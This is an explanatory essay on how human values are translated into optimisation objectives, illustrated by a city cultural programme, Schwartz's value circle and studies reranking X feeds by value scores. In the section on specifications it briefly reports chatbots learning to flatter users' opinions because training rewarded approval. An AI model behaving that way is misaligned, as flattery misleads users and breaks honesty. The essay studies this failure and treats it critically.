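# Translating human values into optimisation goals: how mis-specified objectives cause misalignment

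## Values, objective functions and a running example

Developers train most artificial intelligence (AI) systems by choosing a quantity that a computer can calculate and adjusting the system to make that quantity as large or as small as they can. People usually want things from the system that are harder to calculate, such as fairness, respect for a tradition or room for new things, so someone has to translate these values into a quantity. Value alignment is the problem of making a system's behaviour agree with what the people concerned hold important. One common cause of failure is mis-specification, which occurs when ranking outcomes by the quantity gives a different order from ranking them by what people care about.

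In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory programmed to maximise output. The owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. He warned that when a machine acts too fast for people to interrupt, its makers had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Speed matters because an owner who checks the warehouse every week can correct a bad target before many unsold bottles pile up.

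### Values, goals, preferences and indicators

A value is something that a person or group holds important across many situations, such as tradition or openness. Values are abstract and show only in what people do in particular circumstances. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defines goals as "situated manifestations of values", meaning concrete ends that someone pursues within a given task. For example, a librarian who values tradition may have the goal of restoring an old map collection this year. A preference is a ranking of options in the light of those goals and values, as when the librarian would rather spend money on the maps than on new chairs. Hegemann and colleagues take this hierarchy from *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, which found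 that much of the literature conflates the three concepts.

Hegemann and colleagues illustrate the practical consequences of this difference with a thesis supervisor who is away while a digital assistant answers the mail. A student asks for an extension after a family emergency. The supervisor values consistency and has turned down such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal and cites the rules. The supervisor would have said yes, because in a case this serious care for the student outweighs the rule. The assistant had all the precedents but not the order of importance behind them. It could not have inferred that order from the precedents alone, because a supervisor who cared only about rules would have left the same record.

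The hierarchy is useful for keeping concepts apart, but it is less well supported as a description of how people judge AI systems. When Hegemann and colleagues analysed users' ratings, the answers grouped by whether the system seemed to understand what mattered to the user and whether its actions reflected it, rather than into values, goals and preferences.

AI research uses preferences the most, partly because they are easy to collect by showing someone two answers and asking which is better. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them and 90% treated values as measurable. The exact percentages need some caution because the search began from four well-known papers, most of them on training with human feedback, which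 made it likely to find work on preferences. Annotators also agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined value at all. But the broad pattern fits what McKinlay and colleagues saw in a differently chosen sample.

An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for a value. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers should borrow measurement methods from the social sciences, and uses text that demeans social groups as an example. It starts from a definition, then looks for wording that fits it, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in a text is an indicator. People following written guidelines count the patterns, and the sum of the counts is the measurement. A colleague might then point out that the patterns leave out common slurs, which more careful counting would not fix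 because the fault is in the choice of what to count.

### Objective functions, rewards, losses and optimisers

An objective function is the formula whose result designers build a system to maximise or minimise. The term has several near-synonyms (Rudner and Toner, 2021, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*). They differ mainly in whether the number should go up or down. Training raises a reward, which is a number the system receives for its outputs or actions, and lowers a training loss, which is a number that measures error. The optimiser is the procedure that works out which small adjustment would improve the number, makes that adjustment, and repeats.

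In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, the adjustments change the strengths of connections between simple processing units. Engineers call these strengths "weights", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. "Weight" can also mean the importance of one value relative to another, so "parameters" is a clearer name for the connection strengths.

Suppose a city trains a model to predict how residents will rate cultural events out of ten. For two events the model predicts 7 and 5, and residents give 8 and 5. A common loss, the mean squared error, averages the squared differences:

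((8 − 7)² + (5 − 5)²) / 2 = 0.5

The optimiser changes the parameters slightly to bring the next predictions closer to the actual ratings, and repeats this over many events. The city can then use the predictions to train a second system to propose events, rewarding it for proposals with high predicted ratings. The first model is now a reward model, meaning a model trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer and then used as the objective. The loss falls when the reward model predicts ratings well, and the reward rises when the second system proposes events that the reward model rates highly. Neither measures whether a highly rated season is good for the city.

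In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix treats this gap as a general feature of machine learning. His example is image labelling. Designers want correct labels on pictures that the system has never seen, but they can only calculate how well it labels pictures whose correct labels they already have. Rudner and Toner credit much of the field's progress to tasks where good substitutes for the real goal were easy to find. They count next-word prediction among the successes, as an imperfect but powerful substitute for giving sensible answers. Time spent on a social media site has worked less well as a measure of what users enjoy, though it looks harmless. Disinformation and extremist material can hold some users' attention very effectively, so a recommender that maximises attention learns to show it to them.

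### The city programme

An invented example makes the gap between objective and value something one can calculate. A city's cultural service has 100 slots to fill. It can give them to heritage works, to unfamiliar works from elsewhere, or to sessions in which residents practise living traditions, such as a local dance or craft. Write h, u and p for the number of slots of each kind, so that h + u + p = 100. The residents hold two values. Preserving existing culture covers h and p, because a tradition can survive both in finished works and in people who still know how to do it. Openness covers u. The true value of a programme, meaning how good it is by the residents' own standards, is

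V = √h + √u + √p

The square roots express diminishing returns, so the first heritage work adds 1 to V and the hundredth adds about 0.05. An extra heritage slot adds roughly 1/(2√h), and the same formula holds for u and p. V is highest when an extra slot adds the same amount in all three activities, because otherwise moving a slot to the activity where it adds more would raise V. This happens at 33.3 slots each, where V = 17.32, compared with 10 for a season of only heritage works. (In whole slots, 34, 33 and 33 gives the same V to two decimals.) Under the equal split, preservation receives two-thirds of the slots because it covers two of the three activities.

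The example favours optimisation in two ways. First, V is known, so any shortfall can be calculated exactly, whereas nobody can write down V for a real city. Second, the formula adds different goods together on one scale. Smart and colleagues object that alignment research takes this picture of human values from economics, often without stating it, and that real people and cultures do not fit it. The example still assumes that values add up this way, but an objective that fails under that assumption is unlikely to do better without it.

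A proxy is an objective that a system pursues in place of the true value and that only partly agrees with it. Suppose the service scores a season by counting its heritage works. A season of 50 heritage works, 25 unfamiliar works and 25 practice sessions has a V of 17.07, while a season of 70, 15 and 15 has a V of 16.11. The count is mis-specified because it ranks the second season higher even though its V is lower. An objective of 2V would also differ from V, but it would do no harm because it would rank all seasons in the same order.

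The damage a reversal does depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects outcomes that score high on its objective. A committee that uses the heritage count to choose among three sensible drafts applies little pressure. A computer that searches all 5,151 ways of dividing the 100 slots applies much more, and will fill every slot with a heritage work.

### From a value to a trained system

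The whole path from what people care about to what a system does has seven links:

value → indicator → score → weights → objective → training data → trained system

The service starts with a value, such as preserving existing culture. It chooses an indicator of that value, perhaps how strongly an event's description expresses tradition. An instrument, such as a questionnaire, a panel of readers or software, then scores each event on that indicator. Weights set how much a point of tradition counts relative to a point of openness, and the objective combines the weighted scores in one formula. With only 100 slots to divide, a computer can search for the best programme directly, and no further step is needed. A system that recommends, writes or converses faces too many situations for direct search. Its developers instead collect training data, such as examples and ratings, and the trained system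 depends on both the data and the learning method.

Rudner and Toner describe the same path in less detail, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula, which might reward distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong location. The revealed specification is what the robot does. Mis-specification is a gap between the ideal and design specifications, so a gap between the design and revealed specifications needs another explanation.

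The chain also applies to current language models, even though their developers can state in words how they should behave. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, calls it an emerging best practice for developers to publish such "specifications" or "constitutions". A written principle still has to affect training through some signal that a computer can use. Hegemann and colleagues list the usual signals: what raters prefer, what a grader marks as correct, and what satisfies a rubric written for the task. Each can diverge from the principle. The Singapore document gives the example of chatbots that learn to pander to a user's opinions because their training rewarded answers that users approved of. This can happen without any developer asking for flattery. The document adds that small errors of this kind can produce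 unacceptable results even with a single user whose preferences are clear and fixed.

### Wrong goal, limited data and wrong learning means

McKinlay and colleagues consider it too reductive to trace the entire alignment problem to the difficulty of expressing goals, as they report some researchers do. LaCroix gives a counterexample in which one player picks a number, another has to guess it, and both win if the guess is right. The players have the same aim, but the guesser will often fail because they lack information. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, sorts failures by their source, which allows for such cases.

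A wrong goal is a stated objective that would lead to bad outcomes even if a system learned and pursued it perfectly. With limited data, the intended goal is right, but the evidence about it is too scarce or one-sided for a system to learn it. With wrong learning means, the goal and evidence are adequate, but the learning method misreads the evidence or produces a system that pursues something else.

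A city season with far too many heritage works could result from a formula that counts only heritage works, a survey that reached only members of the historical society, or a learning method based on the assumption that last year's programme showed what residents want.

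## Measuring tradition and openness

Before the city's cultural service can put "preserving existing culture" and "openness" into a formula, it has to choose an indicator for each and a way to score events on it. Psychologists have measured values like these for decades. More recently, computer scientists have used the psychologists' definitions to sort social media feeds, and their experiments give some idea of how much of a value remains after it has been turned into an indicator and scored.

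### Schwartz's circle of values

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that people in all societies recognise. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides them into 19 narrower ones. It defines tradition as "maintaining and preserving cultural, family, or religious traditions" and stimulation as excitement, novelty and change.

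The 19 values form a circle in which neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values tend to conflict. Tradition belongs to the conservation group, together with personal and societal security, obedience to rules, humility and care not to upset others. Openness to change is on the opposite side and includes independent thought, independent action, stimulation and, in part, pleasure. The other values lie along a second axis, from self-enhancement (such as achievement and power) to self-transcendence (such as caring, equality and tolerance).

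The order of values around the circle reflects how well someone can act on two of them in a single decision. Defying an authority, for example, fits with valuing independence and excitement but conflicts with valuing conformity. Schwartz and colleagues expect tradition to conflict more with independent thought than with independent action, because insisting on traditional beliefs limits what people are free to think. They treat the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, so researchers can divide it into 19, ten or four parts to suit their purpose. The distances around the circle are not exact, and two values opposite each other are not necessarily the two in strongest conflict.

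In a test of the theory, 6,059 people in ten countries read 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value, and rated how much each person resembled them. The answers separated into the 19 values and largely followed the predicted order. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found the same 19 values and four larger groups in the answers of 9,590 Chinese participants. Schwartz (2022) concludes that people everywhere experience a conflict between openness to change and conservation. According to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, the theory is the most common model of values among researchers who study personality across cultures.

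Comparing average scores between groups is harder. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes earlier work on a shorter questionnaire from the European Social Survey. Researchers could tell only seven values apart in those data and could not establish that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers in different countries. If a city compares the average tradition scores of long-term residents and recent immigrants, any difference may therefore reflect how the two groups answer questionnaires rather than how strongly they value tradition.

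Researchers can use the opposition between tradition and openness to check a questionnaire. If most people who score high on tradition also score high on independent thought, something is probably wrong with the questions. The opposition is also a reason to measure both values, because a service that scores only tradition has no record of the openness lost as the tradition score rises.

Tradition and openness need separate scores, even though a single scale would take less effort. People who give one high priority tend to give the other low priority, but a single event can have plenty of both or neither. A folk ensemble performing an experimental piece scores high on both tradition and novelty, while an evening of tax advice scores low on both. A single scale from "traditional" to "open" would put both events in the middle.

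### Construct validity

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. An indicator can fall short by leaving out part of the value, like the count of demeaning phrases that omits common slurs, or by picking up something other than the value.

In Schwartz's early questionnaires, some of the questions about tradition concerned customs and religion, but others concerned modesty and contentment with one's lot. A modest atheist with no interest in customs could therefore score as fairly traditional. Of the ten original values, tradition had the lowest internal reliability, meaning that answers to its questions were the least consistent with one another. The 2012 revision moved the questions about modesty to a new value, humility.

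Even a sound questionnaire may measure a slightly different value from the one a city has in mind. Schwartz's tradition includes religious observance and family customs, so a parish pilgrimage would score high whether or not residents count it as culture. Openness is harder to match to a single value. The residents want to encounter unfamiliar works from elsewhere, which could correspond to stimulation or to tolerance (accepting and understanding people who are different), and tolerance is outside Schwartz's openness group. A service that uses stimulation as its indicator will tend to book fireworks, while one that uses tolerance might book a slow film with subtitles.

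Ye and colleagues used the circle to test their own instrument for measuring values. A language model extracted statements of opinion from 791 blogs and judged which values each statement supported or opposed. Most values that the theory places next to each other were close together in the results, but conservation was further from the other groups than the theory predicts.

The researchers compared the results with an older tool that counts words from lists associated with each value. Across the same bloggers, the correlation between the two tools' scores was 0.07 for conservation and 0.04 for openness. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.) The model's openness score correlated slightly more with the word counter's score for self-enhancement, at 0.05. Ye and colleagues accept these small numbers as support because most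 have the sign that the theory predicts, which seems generous. Much of the disagreement may come from the word counter's errors, since it counted the word "money" as a sign that a blogger valued power when the blogger had only mentioned picking some up. But both tools produce a score labelled "conservation", and switching from one to the other would put the same people in an almost unrelated order.

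### Scoring and sorting a feed

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) turned values into a ranking and used it to reorder real users' "For You" feeds on X, formerly Twitter. X orders this feed mainly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click on, like or share a post.

The new ranking starts with scores from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model is given a post, including its images and link descriptions, along with definitions of the 19 values and two examples that the researchers scored by hand. It scores the post on each value with a whole number from 0 to 6, where 0 means the value is absent or contradicted, 1 means the post reflects it slightly, and 6 means the post reflects it strongly.

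The user then gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, positive to see more of it and negative to see less. A program multiplies each of the post's scores (v) by the user's weight for that value (w) and adds up the results:

post score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

It sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest. Posts with equal totals stay in the order that X gave them.

One of the posts that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reproduce is by an Amazon vice-president who offers to explain "The Magic Loop", a method for winning promotions. GPT-4o gave it 6 for achievement, 5 for independent action, 2 for stimulation and 0 for tradition, along with scores for several other values. Suppose a user sets tradition to 1, stimulation to −0.5 and achievement to −0.25, and leaves everything else at 0. The post's total is

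(1 × 0) + (−0.5 × 2) + (−0.25 × 6) = −2.5

A second user wants more openness and sets independent action to 1, stimulation to 0.5 and tradition to −0.5. For this user the same post has a total of

(1 × 5) + (0.5 × 2) + (−0.5 × 0) = 6

Two more of the published posts show what the sorting does with these weights.

| Post | Independent action | Stimulation | Achievement | Tradition | Total, first user | Total, second user |
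|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice from an Amazon vice-president | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0 | −2.5 | 6 |
| Tour of a Tesla supercomputer | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | −2.25 | 1 |
| Rumour about Kamala Harris's campaign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second user gets a sensible order, but the first user asked for tradition and gets a campaign rumour at the top. None of the three posts expresses tradition, so the negative weights alone determine the order, and the post unrelated to any value the user chose ranks first. A real feed has far more than three candidates, but the same thing can happen whenever few of them concern tradition.

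### How well the scores match human judgement

To check GPT-4o's scores, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared them with people's ratings from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,079 people rated 5,211 posts on the same scale of 0 to 6. About 4,500 of the posts had ratings from at least four people. For each post and value, the researchers measured how far GPT-4o's score was from the average rating, and how far each person's rating was from the average of the others.

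GPT-4o's scores were off by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for a single person. Its advantage was larger for tradition, where its error was 0.80 and a person's was 1.05. For stimulation, a person was more accurate, with an error of 0.93 compared with GPT-4o's 1.05. The two were equally accurate for independent thought and independent action. A service that relied on GPT-4o's scores would therefore measure tradition more accurately than most of the values opposite it.

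The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because most posts do not express most values, so a low score is usually close to the human rating. A scorer that gave every post a 0 would have an average error equal to the average human rating. For tradition, Epstein and colleagues report an average rating of 0.68 among posts that GPT-4o had not flagged as traditional in an earlier screening, and 1.68 among posts that it had flagged. The all-zero scorer's average error would therefore exceed 0.80 only if flagged posts made up more than roughly an eighth of the collection. The researchers picked about one post in 19 for its tradition score, though some of the others may also have had high tradition scores. A scorer that could not detect tradition at all might therefore have come close to GPT-4o on this measure.

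GPT-4o does detect something, since people rated the posts it flagged a full point higher than the rest. But its scores seem too high, since it gave the flagged posts 4 or more and people gave them less than 2.

Epstein and colleagues used a different measure and got a result less favourable to GPT-4o. They used each person's ratings of a post to rank the 19 values from most to least expressed, then calculated how well different people's rankings agreed. The average rank correlation was 0.201 between two people and 0.165 between a person and GPT-4o with no further training. The measure overstates disagreement. If two people each see only one value faintly expressed in a post, and choose different ones, their correlation is slightly below zero, even though they agree that the post expresses almost none of the values. This problem affects both averages, but GPT-4o's agreement with people was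 still lower than people's agreement with each other.

The two results are compatible because a scorer can lower its average error by staying close to the middle of people's opinions, but raises its rank correlation by picking out which values stand out in a post. Sorting a feed by tradition requires putting different posts in the right order on one value, and neither number measures that directly.

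Some of the disagreement between people is systematic. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly someone held the value helped to predict whether they saw it in a post. These eight included stimulation and both kinds of independence, but not tradition. Epstein and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.294 by training GPT-4o further on posts that people agreed about, and to 0.334 by also using each person's answers to 25 test questions. A more capable model than GPT-4o would probably make fewer mistakes, but it still could not produce one openness score that matches two people who read the same post differently.

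### Whether people recognised their values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also tested the finished feeds. Their first study involved 141 users of X in the United States, who filled in Schwartz's questionnaire so the researchers knew which values mattered most to them. In each of four rounds, a browser extension collected about 270 posts from the participant's own feed. The participant then saw two columns of 20 posts, one in X's order and the other ranked by a single value that the participant held strongly, and said which column contained more content reflecting that value.

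Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of rounds, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they saw no difference, they recognised the value in about 52% of rounds and guessed correctly in another 24%.

Recognition was 82.4% for tradition (14 of 17 feeds) and 66.7% for stimulation (12 of 18), which suggests that tradition is easier to recognize, but the samples are small and the margins of error overlap widely. Two other openness values, tested on more feeds, also had lower recognition than tradition, with 72.6% of 84 feeds for independent thought and 62.0% of 71 for independent action.

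One explanation Jahanbakhsh and colleagues offer is that X's feed already contains so much openness that adding more makes little visible difference. They measured the strength of each value in a feed by adding up GPT-4o's scores, with less weight for posts lower down, which gives a maximum of about 42. In the ordinary engagement feeds, pleasure (which Schwartz calls hedonism) scored highest at 8.86, followed by stimulation at 7.13. Values that concern oneself averaged 4.14, while those that concern others or society averaged 1.55. The stimulation figure may be somewhat unreliable, because GPT-4o scored this value less accurately than a single person did.

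In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders or all 19. They then saw feeds made from new posts and tried to pick out the one that followed their settings. Those who had changed one value succeeded 72.6% of the time, and those who had changed more than one succeeded 61.5% of the time. After the same allowance for guessing, the two groups recognised their feed in about 45% and 23% of rounds. Changing more values beyond that made little difference.

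X's engagement feed may already contain some of what people ask for, which would partly explain why participants had difficulty telling it apart from their own. In a smaller follow-up, participants compared their feed with a random shuffle of the same posts. Those with all 19 sliders identified their feed correctly 69.4% of the time, compared with 61.0% when the alternative was X's order.

The researchers then compared X's order with the order of the feeds of the 47 people who had access to every slider. The average rank correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse. A random shuffle would also average about 0, so this number alone cannot support Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' interpretation that current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The slider settings provide better evidence, as they had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's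 own answers to the values questionnaire.

The same 47 people tended slightly to avoid raising values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle together. The average correlation between the distance separating two values and the product of their weights was −0.15. The opposition Schwartz describes is therefore present in these data, but it poorly predicts what any one person wants on the screen. Someone may well ask for both more tradition and more novelty, as the city's residents do.

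### What the scores leave out

A post that ridicules the town's annual procession and a photograph of a parking meter both get 0 for tradition, so a user who wants more tradition cannot use the tradition slider to push the ridicule down. If the two posts are equal on everything else, X's original order breaks the tie, and the post that X expects to attract more clicks, which may well be the ridicule, comes first.

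The annotation guidelines in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), a study of Reddit, avoid this by having annotators judge how strongly a sentence expresses a value, whether for or against it, and then separately whether the sentence supports or violates the value. Epstein and colleagues mention that this approach found a strongly negative stance towards conformity in a forum for abolishing the monarchy. On a scale from 0 to 6, that forum could get the same conformity score as one about carpentry. Ye and colleagues instead use a signed score, which is the probability that a statement supports a value minus the probability that it opposes it, and they record no score when the value is irrelevant. Ridicule of the procession would then get a negative score, and the parking meter would get no score.

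A signed score would still measure what a text expresses, not the effect of the event it describes. Suppose the city's service scores its programme by the descriptions in the brochure. A gala that "celebrates three centuries of our proud heritage" might get a 6. A notice that reads "Thursday, 7 pm, clog dancing, beginners welcome" might get a 1, although the beginners are the people who will keep the dance alive. The service could also raise the second score to 6 by rewriting the notice, without changing the class.

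A text that expresses a value also does not necessarily appeal to people who hold it. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled texts from two collections already labelled with Schwartz's values. They asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts, and compared the answers with the values those people held. Only 5% of the texts from one collection and 10% from the other matched their labels. Han and colleagues attribute this to the labellers' biases and stereotypes. Many labels may instead correctly describe what a text is about but be poor predictors of who will agree with it. Under either explanation, traditional people may not choose a feed full of posts about tradition.

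Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a related gap when 13 people thought aloud while moving the sliders. One participant cared about nature but turned the value down, saying that discussions of it on X bring out the worst in people. Another turned up achievement to see more posts about AI. The settings accurately reflected what the two people wanted in their feeds, but were misleading evidence of what they valued.

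The choice of posts was also limited because X had selected the 200 to 270 posts for each round by its usual method before GPT-4o scored them. A user who asked for tradition therefore got the most traditional posts among those that X expected to be engaging. Posts about local customs that few people click on may never have reached GPT-4o. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a platform could do better by applying values earlier, when it selects posts from everything available.

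Success in recognising a feed is therefore limited evidence that the feed serves the value. Participants would recognise a column of slogans about heritage as easily as a column that taught them something about it. Recognition does show that the scores and weights had an effect people could see and name, which is evidence most objectives lack. Each person used the system in a single session, so the studies could not establish whether a month with the new feed would make anyone more attached to a tradition or more open to new things.

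### A larger library of values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) aimed for a broad set of values rather than a structured one. They collected 145 values from six published lists, ranging from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs to the values of Reddit communities. They removed those that a language model could not judge from a single post, leaving 111, and then merged values that often occurred in the same posts, leaving 78. Their browser extension lets users give any of these values more or less weight, and re-ranks their X feed as they read.

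The scoring has three levels (absent, weakly present and strongly present), which is coarser than in the study of Schwartz's values. In a test on 12 of the values, the model's average error was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.61 for a single human annotator. In an experiment with 257 people, those given the whole library could express what they wanted more precisely than those given the values from only one list.

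The library does not record which values conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues consider this an important limitation because any ranking promotes some values at the expense of others. Researchers also can't check the scores against expected opposites. The merging step can't identify conflicts because it uses only data on which values occur together. A post about an old festival that young people have reinvented, for example, can express both tradition and novelty, even if the two conflict elsewhere.

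In use, though, the two systems differ less than this suggests. The sliders for Schwartz's values also move independently, and the weighted sum has no term for conflict between values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their interface hid some of the tensions. They used the circle to choose a balanced set of values and to interpret the weights people set, but not to sort the posts.

Diversity of content was one of the values that Kolluri and colleagues removed, because nobody can identify it from an individual post. Any method that scores items one at a time has the same limitation, which is serious for openness. If the city's service filled 33 slots with concerts by one visiting orchestra, the orchestra would become familiar to residents after a few evenings, but the description of each concert would still get the same novelty score as the first.

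## Combining conflicting values in one objective

After scoring each value, the cultural service has to combine the scores in one formula, and the formula's structure can matter more than its weights. If we leave out the practice sessions for now to simplify the arithmetic, the 100 slots are divided between heritage works (h) and unfamiliar works (u). The true value is then √h + √u, which peaks at 14.14 when each gets 50 slots.

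### Three formulas for the same two values

Suppose the service considers heritage very slightly more important and gives it a weight of 0.51, with 0.49 for unfamiliar works. The simplest objective is linear:

0.51h + 0.49u

Replacing an unfamiliar work with a heritage work always adds 0.02 to the score, however many heritage works the season already has. The highest-scoring season therefore has 100 heritage works and no unfamiliar ones, and its true value is 10. Swapping the two weights makes 100 unfamiliar works the highest-scoring season, and equal weights give every split the same score. No pair of weights makes a mixed season score higher than both extremes.

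A concave objective builds in diminishing returns:

0.51√h + 0.49√u

Its best season has h/u = (0.51/0.49)², or about 52 heritage works and 48 unfamiliar ones. That season's true value is within 0.01 of the maximum. Errors in the weights also reduce the true value less. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 69 heritage works and 31 unfamiliar ones, still with a true value of 13.87.

A constrained objective keeps the linear formula but sets a floor, such as at least 30 unfamiliar works. The best season then has 70 heritage works and 30 unfamiliar ones, with a true value of 13.84. The weights hardly matter, since a heritage weight of 0.99 would give the same season as 0.51. The floor determines the result, so someone has to justify the number 30, and a 31st unfamiliar work will never get a slot. Floors can also conflict, since a season of 100 works cannot include at least 60 heritage works and at least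 50 unfamiliar ones.

The concave formula does best here because it has the same shape as the true value. A real service would have to find out that shape, and the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes a way to do this by interview. The analyst asks which level of performance is halfway in value between the worst and the best, then asks the same question about each half and draws a curve through the answers. In the guide's example of an emergency call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds about 10.

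Even if each curve is right, adding them is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on a third. According to the guide, the warning sign is that a person asked about a trade-off answers "it depends". A resident might give up several unfamiliar works for one more heritage concert, but only if the practice sessions go ahead, because otherwise nobody will be left to play the music. The formula √h + √u + √p cannot represent this preference because its trade-off between h and u is the same whatever the value of p.

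### What a weight means

A weight only has meaning relative to the scale of its indicator. Suppose the service starts counting unfamiliar works in hours, at two hours a slot, without changing the weights. The linear objective becomes 0.51h + 0.98u, and the best season switches from all heritage to all unfamiliar works, even though nobody's opinion of heritage has changed. The optimum of the concave objective moves from 52 heritage works to 35.

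Putting every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100 does not solve the problem, because the result then depends on the range that the scale covers. Suppose one draft programme scores 4.2 for tradition and 1 for openness, while another scores 4.0 and 5. If the worst draft on each value gets 0 and the best gets 100, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the first draft 60 points and the second 40. The first draft wins because it scores 0.2 higher on tradition, even though it scores 4 lower on openness.

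The Government Analysis Function therefore rejects weights based only on a criterion's name. People may, for instance, give safety a very high weight even though the options hardly differ in safety. It recommends swing weighting, in which people compare the improvements from worst to best on each criterion. In the example, the service would ask residents whether going from 4.0 to 4.2 in tradition matters more than going from 1 to 5 in openness, and few would say that it does.

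Training adds another complication because one reward may be much easier to earn than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). They then lowered the weight on length to make correctness the priority. On a set of hard competition problems, cutting this weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25.

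Changing the form of the objective worked better. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. With their own training method, this raised accuracy on the competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The original model had got 55.4% right, so training with two separate rewards had slightly reduced accuracy, which mattered most. The gain is small in absolute terms, since the set has only 30 problems. Across the other four test sets, accuracy rose on two, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on one.

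Adding up rewards can also erase differences between them. A common training procedure compares several answers to the same question and rescales each answer's total reward using the group's average and spread. With two answers, totals of 0 and 1 give the same training signal as totals of 0 and 2, so earning both rewards counts no more than earning one. Liu and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each reward separately before adding them. In robotics, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) warns that simply summing terms of very different magnitudes can unbalance training.

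### Compromises that linear weights cannot reach

In the city programme, every slot taken from one activity goes to the other, so the possible seasons lie on a straight line. Other trade-offs are curved. Suppose the service can afford only one of three festivals, which score as follows.

| Festival | Preservation | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 10 |

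The mixed festival is efficient, meaning that no other option is at least as good on both values and better on one. It scores only 4 out of 10 on each value because two half-length programmes each need their own stage and rehearsals. With a weight of w on preservation and 1 − w on openness, the heritage festival totals 10w, the unfamiliar one totals 10(1 − w) and the mixed one always totals 4. At least one of the first two totals is 5 or more, so the mixed festival never ranks first. If it scored 6 on each value, it would rank first for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

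*ParetoHqD* (2025) makes this objection to using linear weights when training language models on several goals at once, where trade-offs may have the same shape. *SURF* (2026) lists alternatives that include the epsilon-constraint method and Tchebycheff scalarisation. The epsilon-constraint method is the floor described earlier. If openness must be at least 3, two options qualify, and the mixed festival has the higher preservation score. Tchebycheff scalarisation minimises the largest shortfall from an ideal point, here 10 on both values. The mixed festival's largest shortfall is 6, compared with 10 for each of the other two options, so it is chosen.

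Whether the linear formula is wrong to rule out the mixed festival depends on what the city can do over time. If the city alternates between heritage and unfamiliar festivals, it averages 5 on both values, compared with 4 for the mixed festival. But alternating doesn't help residents who will leave within a year, or a tradition that cannot survive a year without an audience.

### Values with no common scale

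All these formulas compare amounts of different values, which some critics consider a mistake. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argue in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that reducing everyone's concerns to one number is "impossible, unnecessary, and undesirable". They would rather set boundaries and react quickly when something goes wrong, as legal systems do. They accept that a single number may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner.

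Philosophers argue that a person's values cannot always be scored on a single scale. Suppose a resident cannot say whether a season of old church music is better or worse than a season of new foreign theatre. If the two were equally good, one extra concert should make the music season better than the theatre season, yet the resident may still be unable to choose. In that case, neither season was better and they were not equal, so no pair of numbers describes the resident's view. A sceptic can answer that the resident is merely unsure which season is better, and that one extra concert is too small to settle the doubt.

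Some definite preferences also cannot be expressed as a single formula. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives the example of lexicographic preferences. Someone with these preferences might always choose the season with more heritage, however small the difference, and consider openness only to break ties. If heritage and openness are counted in whole slots, a large enough weight on heritage produces the same choices, but if they vary continuously, no utility function can.

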